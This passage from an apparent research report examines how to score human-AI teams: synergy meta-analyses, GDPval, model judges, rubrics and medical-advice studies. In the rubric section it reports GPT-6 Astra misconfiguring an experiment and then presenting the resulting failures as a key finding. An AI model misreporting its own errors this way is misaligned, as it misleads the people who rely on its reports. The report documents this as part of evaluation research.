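In more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. The AI got 27 percent of the hotel reviews wrong, so the ceiling cannot explain the loss on that task.

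All of these experiments predate current models, and most used older kinds of AI that classify or predict but do not write. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Uplift was similar to before, at g = 0.53, and synergy was again negative, at −0.35.

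Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons count toward the synergy figure, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. Those 171 may not be typical, and the figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers missed, since they checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two sets of studies that barely overlap both show negative synergy, so older technology alone is unlikely to explain it. But the newer set covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few tests of the strongest models of 2026.

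In the newer studies, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work helps. The newer finding is still exploratory, because studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

### When people overrule the model

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to explain negative synergy. A team's answer differs in correctness from the model's in only two ways: the team can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Therefore

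t − a = (share of answers corrected) − (share of answers spoiled)

A person who catches many errors can still lower the score by overruling the model too often when it is right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a formal condition. Assume that the AI is more accurate than the person, and that the final decision follows both whenever they agree. Synergy then occurs if and only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. They checked their conditions against seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In one of these studies, radiologists classified knee injuries from MRI scans with a simulated AI:

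| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 947 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 202 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 46 | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 82 |

The radiologists scored 76.3 percent alone, the AI 80.2 percent and the two together 77.3 percent, so synergy was about −3 points. Out of 1,548 decisions, the final answer was right 203 times when the AI was wrong, and wrong 249 times when the AI was right.

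Synergy was positive in three of the seven studies, and in all three, clinicians working alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and synergy was negative. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same reversal. Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in the knee study, the radiologists lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their own mistakes, which suggests a different explanation. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice in only 46 of 284.

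Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone may be lying. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini and from more than 420 people without special expertise. After leaving out the factual questions that were too easy for the model, they tested several ways of combining the answers on 952 items.

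The model alone scored 68.9 percent, and the people's majority answers scored 49.9 percent. The best combination used the model's answer unless measures of confidence favoured the people's. It scored 69.3 percent, a synergy of 0.4 points. The study had far too few items to distinguish this from zero. Xu and colleagues estimate its power to detect such an effect at 5.4 percent.

A much larger gain was possible. The formula's ceiling was 31.1 points, but a method that only chooses between two existing answers cannot fix an item that both partners got wrong. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of items, so perfect choices would have raised the score to about 78 percent. The combination achieved less than a twentieth of that gain because nobody could tell in advance which items these were. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on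 the deception tasks its confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the items on which the model was least confident. Before answering, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on the 122 items in this test rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The model alone scored 37.7 percent, so their lead over it was 0.6 points, or less than one item.

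Xu and colleagues attribute this uplift mainly to people adopting correct suggestions. On items where the model's answer was right, people improved by 17.4 points, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall uplift. On items where it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With so few items, a modest benefit there is still possible, but there is little sign that participants caught the model's errors. The researchers found that wrong suggestions could distract people from careful reading, especially on tedious tasks, and that people tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

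These results may differ from the radiologists' because of when people saw the AI's answer or how much expertise they had. The radiologists were trained to diagnose and committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while the online participants saw the suggestions first and often had little idea of the answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have caught more of GPT-5-mini's errors on the science questions. In both studies the ceiling was well above the team score, and the participants' difficulty was knowing when to trust the model.

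### Teams that beat both partners

Some teams achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with advice from a conventional planning algorithm, and some also had a language model's recommendation. The teams with the language model averaged 0.534 on the study's measure of performance. People without the language model and the language model without people both did worse, and the better of these two baselines averaged 0.484. The synergy of 0.05 is a gain of about 10 percent and is very unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part. However, the experiment used only three fixed patterns of demand, and other patterns might have given a different result.

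Riedl and Weidmann examined what makes a good team, using data that Chang, Anderson and Hofman had collected with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each of the 667 participants answered three questions alone and then nine others in conversation with an AI, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

A simple comparison of percentages would mix up good participants with easy questions. Riedl and Weidmann separate the two with an item response model, a method that examiners use to score people who have sat different questions. For person i working alone on question j,

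P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ is the person's ability alone and βⱼ is the difficulty of the question. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50 percent, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73 percent. For the same person working with an AI,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ))

where κᵢ is the person's ability with the AI, and γⱼ is the change in the question's difficulty when an AI is available. Because γⱼ belongs to the question, a participant doesn't appear to be a good collaborator merely for having drawn questions that the AI finds easy.

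The model with two abilities predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with only θ, which suggests that working with an AI takes a separate skill. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did well alone were only somewhat more likely to do well with the AI. Three questions give a noisy measure of anyone's ability, and that noise can make the two abilities look more different than they are. Among participants who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was higher, at 0.64. Even at the top of that estimate's confidence range, 38 percent of the variation in ability with the AI was unrelated to people's ability when working alone.

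People gained about 24 points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann had earlier put these gains at 29 and 23 points. They call the gains synergy, but this report calls them uplift because they are measured against people working alone. People alone got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama 39 percent. Adding the gains to the people's score gives about 80 percent with GPT-4o and 72 percent with Llama. Synergy was therefore roughly 8 or 9 points with GPT-4o, measured against the model alone, and the full 16 with Llama, measured against people alone because they did better than Llama.

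The participants did more than copy the AI's answers. They improved even on questions that the AI "could not solve alone", although by less than on the others. That category includes any question that the AI got right in no more than half of its attempts, so the AI could still have supplied some of the answers. In a stricter comparison, limited to questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that teams did 4.6 points better than the more accurate partner would have done alone.

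They think conversation is the reason. For comparison, they fitted a related model to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On average, teams did better than either the person or the AI alone in all three tasks. Yet on every one of the 23 questions the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. The teams achieved between 21 and 38 percent of the gain available from always choosing the answer of whichever partner was right.

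The two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and kind of AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversation made the difference. Conversation alone isn't enough to produce synergy, since *AutoAnalysis* found negative synergy on average among studies of generative AI. Current models are also far ahead of GPT-4o and would leave much less room for synergy on the same questions.

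The reanalysis also shows that reports of synergy can mislead when a test has too few questions, not just too few people. One of the three tasks had only 20 questions, taken from a law school admissions test, and teams beat the better partner on it by about 4 points. Readers care about legal reasoning in general, not those 20 questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample of many possible ones, the 95 percent interval for the advantage ran from −2.1 to 9.9 points, so it might disappear with other questions.

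### What an accuracy score leaves out

The third premise is correct when the model's accuracy is close to the ceiling. A person can add at most 1 − a to the score of a model with accuracy a, and even if the person catches half of the model's errors, an evaluator may need thousands of answers to detect the improvement. When the model's accuracy is further from the ceiling, teams often improve on it less than they could. Low synergy on such a task may therefore mean that people lack good ways of spotting the model's errors, and a better interface or more expert partners might change the result.

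The premise is too strong if "contribution" means anything a person might add, because an accuracy score counts every error equally and some errors cost much more than others. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Nineteen of the errors cost $100 each, and one costs $50,000. A reviewer catches the $50,000 error, misses the other 19 and introduces five new ones that cost $100 each. Accuracy falls from 98.0 to 97.6 percent, so synergy is negative, but the total cost of errors falls from $51,900 to $2,400.

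Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, and recommend scores that weight errors by their expected harm. Weighting does not solve the problem of sample size. If a serious error occurs once in a thousand decisions, an evaluator must either study many thousands of decisions to learn how often people catch it or plant such errors.

They also ask researchers to report time and money. A person usually slows a model down, but someone who notices after ten minutes that the model is analysing last year's figures by mistake can save hours of computing. If the model would eventually have found the mistake and reached the same answer anyway, an accuracy score wouldn't show that saving.

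It is harder to score how well an answer fits the person's purpose. The sales manager may know that the board compares quarters without one-off orders, so the full total of her column would mislead them. If she tells the model to leave out a large one-off order, the more useful figure counts as wrong because the answer key contains the full total.

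## Ambiguous and context-dependent tasks: what stands in for an answer key

According to the fourth premise, no common scoring rule exists for work where a person's contribution matters, because the right result depends on that person's aims and situation. Evaluators score such work anyway, by having experts compare finished documents, writing lists of criteria, or using another model as the judge. How well these substitutes work depends partly on why the task has no answer key.

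### Four reasons for a missing answer key

People tend to call all such tasks ambiguous, but they differ in ways that matter to a grader.

- Ambiguity: the words of a request have several readings. If the sales manager asks for "our top five customers", she may mean the five that spent the most or the five that ordered most often. Each reading has a definite answer.
- Underspecification: the request leaves out needed facts. The request for a board summary is clear English, but it doesn't mention that the board wants one page or that a postponed hotel order caused the dip.
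- Context-dependence: the quality of the result depends on where someone uses it. A page that calls the second month "weak" may suit a board that knows the business and do damage in a loan application, even if every fact on it is correct.
- Contested standards: informed people disagree about what a good result is. Two directors who know everything the manager knows may still disagree about whether the summary should recommend closing the warehouse or only set out the figures.

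A clarifying question helps with all four, but it fully cures only the first.

| | A question the model could ask | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | By revenue or by number of orders? | Everything, since the task now has an answer key |
| Underspecification | Is there a reason for the dip in the second month? | The missing fact, if the manager knows it and the model asks about it |
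| Context-dependence | Who will read this? | Some of it, since the manager can describe her board but can't predict every reaction |
| Contested standards | Should it make a recommendation? | Whose standard to apply, but not which standard is better |

When the model asks a question also matters, because the manager can't answer an early question about an aim she only discovers from a first draft. Evaluators can also score whether a model asks good questions, but in a test that grades finished documents, the model usually has nobody to ask.

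### What the grader cannot see

An ordinary benchmark gives an output y the score s(y). For the board summary, the score is

s(y, g, c)

where g is what the manager is trying to achieve and c is the context, including her board, her company and the history behind the figures. The grader sees neither g nor c in full. The best an outsider can do is to average over the aims and contexts that fit what they do see:

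ŝ(y) = Σ P(g, c | what the grader sees) × s(y, g, c)

Suppose draft A leads with the sales trend and draft B with the warehouse. A is worth 90 points and B 40 to a manager whose board cares about the trend, while A is worth 30 and B 85 to a manager whose board is about to vote on the warehouse. A grader who thinks 60 percent of managers are in the first position gives A an expected score of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 and B a score of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 85 = 58. The grader therefore prefers A, which is sensible for managers in general, but B is worth 55 points more to the manager whose board is about to vote on the warehouse.

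Hiring more graders doesn't fix this. Ten outsiders with the same information will make much the same guess about the manager, so their average will still favour A. Extra graders reduce random error, but this error comes from something none of them know.

The manager's aims can also change as she works, so g may differ between the start and end of the exchange. A grader would then need to know which g to use. If two models lead her to different conclusions about what the board needs, their final drafts may be attempts at different tasks.

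An evaluator can remove most of the difficulty by writing the missing facts into the prompt. The request might become: "Write one page for the board. Lead with the case for and against closing the warehouse. Explain that a hotel chain moved a large order from the second month to the third." A stranger can now grade most of the result using only the prompt.

But somebody had to know about the hotel order, decide that the warehouse mattered most, and put both into words. The manager and the model would have done this together in ordinary use, but in the test the task writer does it before the model starts. The score is still useful to people who can write complete instructions, but it doesn't measure how well a model helps someone who can't yet.

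### GDPval: comparing models' work with professionals' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to score realistic office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI chose nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP, then selected the predominantly digital occupations with the largest total wages in those sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and may involve spreadsheets, slide decks, design files or video.

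There is no answer key, so for a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and the others by models. The comparison was only roughly blind because some models had recognisable habits. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

Evaluators who rank outputs don't have to define good work in advance. An experienced professional can recognise that one set of slides is clearer than another without a rule for clarity. Ranking can also keep working as models improve, since a test-maker can replace the human work with stronger work once models beat it.

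But the method is slow. OpenAI took three samples from each model for each task and had three experts grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so testing one model used roughly a working year of expert time. Such a benchmark produces a usable score but fails the first premise's requirement that scoring take little effort.

A ranking also doesn't show whether either piece of work is good enough. When OpenAI asked more experts to review a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29 percent of ratings, they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in about 23 percent, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version.

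GDPval mainly avoids hidden aims by choosing tasks that have few of them. The prompt contains the full context, and the model gets no feedback from a client. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. They list these choices among the benchmark's limitations and say that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is.

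In a modified version of the tasks, the prompts averaged 42 percent of their original length and omitted details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work on these prompts lower, in particular because the model struggled to work out the context.

This is direct evidence that context written into the prompt contributes to the score. It doesn't test collaboration, because GPT-5 had to guess what was missing and couldn't ask. A model that asks a sensible question might be as useful to a real client as one that guesses well, but only good guesses could raise the score here. Much of the missing detail was also relatively easy to recover, since a model can search a folder for the right spreadsheet. Other context, such as an upcoming board vote on a warehouse, may not be recorded in any file.

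Scores on the standard version rose quickly. In OpenAI's original test, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as equal to or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a December 2025 review that covers GPT-5.2, discusses a win rate of 70.9 percent against professionals.

More recent results compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models the 220 public tasks with a command line and a web browser, and converts blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the list with 1890 points. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The rating indicates how a model would do against another rated model, but not how often a client would prefer its work to a professional's.

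Agents also still do GDPval tasks alone. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 60, but each turn is a step the agent takes with its tools, not an exchange with a client.

### Models as judges

Comparing outputs would be cheap if a model could grade them as an expert does. OpenAI trained a model to grade the public GDPval tasks. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

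The five-point difference makes the grader look almost as good as an expert, but the comparison is a little flattering. Suppose that one piece of work really is better in each pair, and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A perfect grader would then agree with a given expert 82 percent of the time, well above 71. By the same reasoning, a grader that agrees with experts 66 percent of the time picks the better work about 75 percent of the time, compared with 82 for an expert.

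The calculation ignores ties and treats all disagreement as error, but some disagreement isn't error when standards are contested. If one expert values a thorough report and another a short one, no grader can agree with both, and a single "correct" ranking would hide the disagreement.

OpenAI's figures are from 2025, and judges have changed since. In Baig and colleagues' more recent benchmark of research proposals, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels clearly less often than another researcher would have. This shows that a recent model can still be a poor substitute for experts on a question where the experts mostly agree. It doesn't show that judges in general have got worse, because the benchmark tests research taste, on which models may be unusually weak.

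How much a judge's errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, and the judge may still rank models correctly. If the judge consistently favours longer reports or one company's style, extra comparisons will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Averaging also doesn't help a manager who has to judge a single summary before sending it. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not regard their automatic grader as a full substitute.

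### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

Programming offers a good check on automatic scoring because the same code can have both an answer key and demanding reviewers. Benchmarks use tests as the answer key. In a real open-source project, the maintainers responsible for the code read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards partly to explain why experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI in one of its trials. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent's code passed all the original developers' tests in 38 percent of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points.

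METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None was ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The full tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

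Four submissions is a small sample, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. A follow-up in March 2026 improved on both. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes to code from SWE-bench Verified, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

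The maintainers would have merged between about a third and a half of the AI changes that passed the tests, depending on the model. To see how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. If the scores are adjusted so that 68 percent counts as a perfect score, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were good enough.

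Passing the tests on SWE-bench Verified was weak evidence that a change was good, but the tests were much more reliable at identifying bad changes. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid solution had failed the tests.

Other tests may instead make a model's score too low because context is missing. OpenAI points out that developers wrote these issues and changes to collaborate with other people, often over long discussions. The description of a problem may therefore omit something that the tests require, and tests written for one solution may reject another that works equally well.

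Only part of this supports the fourth premise. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which are objective faults that better tests could catch. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These cases are closer to the board summary, since another project might have accepted the same code. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human-written changes, which suggests that standards are partly contested even within a project.

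The models also had one attempt each and no feedback. A maintainer who writes "please add documentation" may get an acceptable change a few minutes later, so the researchers don't treat the rejections as proof of what the models can't do. The results also don't show how current models would perform, because the newest one in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap seemed to widen over time, but that trend disappeared when the researchers counted only models that were the best at their release.

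### How many judgements before an organisation can stop checking

Expert review is also slow for organisations that use AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 produced GDPval work 90 times faster than a professional. They then added 109 minutes for a professional to review each result, and 404 minutes to redo the task whenever the model's version was worse than the human one. With that time included, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since much of the work judged worse was still usable, but it explains why a company would want to know when it can skip the review.

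Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, calculate how many expert judgements that decision requires. In their set-up, one AI system writes an answer and a second scores it. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. If an answer reaches the minimum within those attempts, the company uses it without review. Otherwise the task goes to an expert.

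Before the company adopts a rule, its experts judge a sample of the answers that candidate rules would have released. Suppose the company tolerates an error rate of α. If R judged answers contain B errors, the evidence for the rule is

p = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α. With α = 5 percent and no errors at all, p falls below 0.05 after 59 answers. Cho and Sun compare several rules at once and correct for this, so each rule needs stronger evidence than in the example.

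Real systems make some errors, which raises the number quickly. For a fixed set of rules and a fixed automation target, Cho and Sun prove that the required number of judgements grows in proportion to

[log(1/δ) + log(1/η)] / Δ²

where δ is the accepted risk of approving a rule that makes too many errors, η is the accepted risk of missing the automation target, and Δ is the margin between the tolerated error rate and the actual one. Halving the margin means about four times as many judgements. For a single rule with a 5 percent tolerance and 80 percent power, the usual approximation gives about 630 judged answers if the true error rate is 3 percent, and about 2,740 if it is 4 percent.

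They also prove that no procedure can avoid this growth, even with unlimited runs of the AI. Two workflows can produce identical answers and scores and differ only in how often an expert would find the answers wrong. More runs can't distinguish them, so someone who knows the standard has to check the answers.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with a 5 percent error tolerance. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of tasks the AI could handle without review rose from 2.5 to 24.17 percent on average, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores from the AI verifier either exceeded the 5 percent limit or automated at most 1.3 percent of the tasks. This is further evidence against trusting a model judge's confidence without checking it, although questions about financial figures are more like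 the sum than the board summary.

The company solves its problem by using graders who already know g and c from the formula for hidden aims. Its own experts know what its clients expect and which mistakes it can't accept. The result therefore applies only to that company. Another firm with different standards has to collect its own judgements, and the company itself needs new ones if it changes the AI system, because the guarantee assumes a fixed workflow. Expert judgement can therefore be a sound standard for deploying a model without providing a common scale for comparing models across users.

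### Can a good rubric make any task checkable?

A critic of the fourth premise could say that evaluators just need better rubrics. A rubric breaks a judgement into criteria that a person or model can check one at a time. For the board summary, the criteria might be that the draft fits on one page, gives the correct total, explains the hotel order and presents both sides of the warehouse decision. A stranger can check each of these in seconds. If experts can write such a rubric for a board summary, they can presumably write one for a legal memo or a research plan, which would make almost any task verifiable.

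This is a serious objection, because evaluators already use rubrics for complex work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a test called AA-Briefcase to its index of model performance. It simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files, and it uses rubrics and pairwise comparisons to judge correctness, analysis and presentation. Developers can also use rubrics in training, rewarding a model for meeting a rubric much as they reward it for matching an answer key. METR notes that if model judges can provide useful rewards for messier work, the gap between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

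Rubrics work well for requirements that someone can state in advance. They can catch a wrong total, a missing section or a conclusion that the data contradict. They also make graders more consistent and make the standard visible to anyone who wants to dispute it.

The total rubric score is harder to interpret. Suppose each piece of work has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95 percent, but it meets all 20 requirements only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). A client who needs all 20 would have to correct nearly two thirds of the pieces.

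Researchers at Epoch AI found a large gap between rubric scores and acceptable work when they tested models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had one attempt, no human help and about the same background information as a new employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric's criteria on average. Yet on every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

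Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a report can meet many criteria for structure and presentation even though its central claim is wrong. Whoever writes the rubric can give the central claim more weight, but has to foresee which mistake will matter most.

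The standard also depends on the employer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes the models' professional outputs as matching industry standards. In the same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees. The tasks were different, so both statements may be true. But even on the same task, work that is normal in an industry may not be what a particular employer wants.

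Rubrics therefore weaken the fourth premise without refuting it. The claim that no scoring rule exists is too strong, because experts can write a usable rule for much open-ended work once they know what the client wants. But they can't write one rule that serves every client, and where standards are contested, the rubric's author has to pick a side or give credit to both.

Rubrics have the same problem as the completed prompt. To write a good one for her summary, the manager would have to work out that the warehouse matters more than the trend, which may be part of what she wanted the model's help with. If she writes it before the conversation, it can't include what she learns from the first draft. If she writes it afterwards, it reflects the result of that one conversation, and she might have reached a different conclusion with another model.

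## Whether scores earned alone predict results with a person

The difficulty of scoring people and models together would matter much less if solo scores predicted how well people and models do together. Evaluators could keep testing models alone, and a company choosing an assistant for its staff could buy the one with the highest score. For this to work, solo scores would have to rank models in the same order as team scores. For the company to judge what an upgrade is worth, the differences between solo scores would also have to roughly predict the size of the differences between team scores.

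### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, the experiment whose data Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared solo and team scores on the same 396 questions. They took the questions from MMLU after screening out faulty ones, and collected answers from people alone, from each model alone, and from people in conversation with a model.

In the conversation condition, a participant saw the question next to a chat window and had to send at least one message before choosing an answer. Participants could use the chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama, as they liked, but they couldn't copy and paste the question. Chang and colleagues reasoned that someone with a question of their own usually has it in their head, with no text to paste. Some participants tried each question alone before opening the chat, and others went straight to the chatbot.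 The dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

For the solo scores, each model received the full text of every question 50 times and answered in its own words. The table compares these scores with those of the people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
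| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o alone scored an average of 25 points higher than Llama alone. People with GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people with Llama, and only 5 points higher among those who had tried the question first. The gap shrank because people with GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower than GPT-4o did alone, while people with Llama scored about 6 points higher than Llama did alone.

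GPT-4o stayed ahead in every subject in the table, so the solo scores did predict the better model. But this was easy to predict because the two models were so far apart. The size of the gap can matter as much to a buyer as which model is better. For example, Chang and colleagues note that a small model that runs on the user's own device may be the sensible choice if its users do only slightly worse.

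A model's solo accuracy on a question was a poor guide to the accuracy of people using that model. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, so solo accuracy accounted for only a fifth of the variation between questions. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if people with the model had matched its solo accuracy. The correlation with how much people improved on their unaided answers was even lower, at about 0.26. A formula that combined the model's solo accuracy with people's unaided accuracy reached a correlation of 0.63 at best.

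A model's solo score also depends on how evaluators ask the questions. Many leaderboards make the model answer with a single letter, which gives it no room to work through the problem. GPT-4o got 49 percent of the high school mathematics questions right when tested this way with a few worked examples, compared with 85 percent when it could answer in free text. The letter-only scores differed from the human-AI team scores by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores differed by 10.

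The choice of test affects Riedl and Weidmann's result. They found positive synergy with GPT-4o using a solo score of 71 percent, which matches its average on the letter-only test across all 396 questions. When GPT-4o answered in free text, it averaged about 87 percent, more than the roughly 80 percent its users reached. Synergy with GPT-4o is therefore negative against this more realistic baseline. Synergy with Llama shrinks but stays positive, since Llama averaged about 64 percent in free text and its users reached about 72 percent.

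### Medical advice for the general public

ChatBench's participants could see the whole question and four possible answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied a task where people have to work out for themselves what is worth mentioning. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or a persistent cough, and asked them to imagine the symptoms were their own. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.)

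Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

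When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent.

The control group chose the level of care about as well as the chatbot users did and was better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If 34.5 percent of the chatbot users had named a relevant condition, those odds would put the control group at about 48 percent. On this measure, uplift was therefore negative compared with ordinary web searches, even though the models alone were nearly perfect.

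Part of the 60-point drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Scores for choosing the level of care don't have this problem, because everyone picks exactly one level. Those scores fell by about 12 points, which is still a large drop for a task where random guessing scores 20 percent.

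Bean and colleagues also checked whether scores on a standard medical benchmark would have predicted how well people did with the models. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in the study's scenarios from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

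The researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, and current models are much stronger. Newer models may also be better at asking patients about symptoms they haven't mentioned. But an exam that supplies all the relevant symptoms can't test that skill, so rising exam scores are weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

### Where the right answers get lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time when it had the full scenario, but the medical transcripts show that it mentioned one in only 65.7 percent of its conversations with participants. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, which lowered the rate by roughly another 30 points.

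Much of the first loss came from participants giving the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's opening message left out important details. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors expect omissions and ask questions to fill the gaps.

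The same thing happened with ordinary mathematics problems. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36 percent of these conversations, a wrong one in 21 percent, and no clear answer in 43 percent. In most cases, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question. Many people asked something related but different, or left out a number the problem depended on.

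The usual explanation, that people ignore good advice, covers only about a third of those failures. In the rest, people never received good advice. A ban on copying and pasting probably made this worse than it would be for a student who could paste in a worksheet from the screen, but the sales manager would have nothing to paste about the hotel order.

In the medical study, the second loss had more to do with how participants read the output. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out correct suggestions than someone choosing at random. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek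 emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

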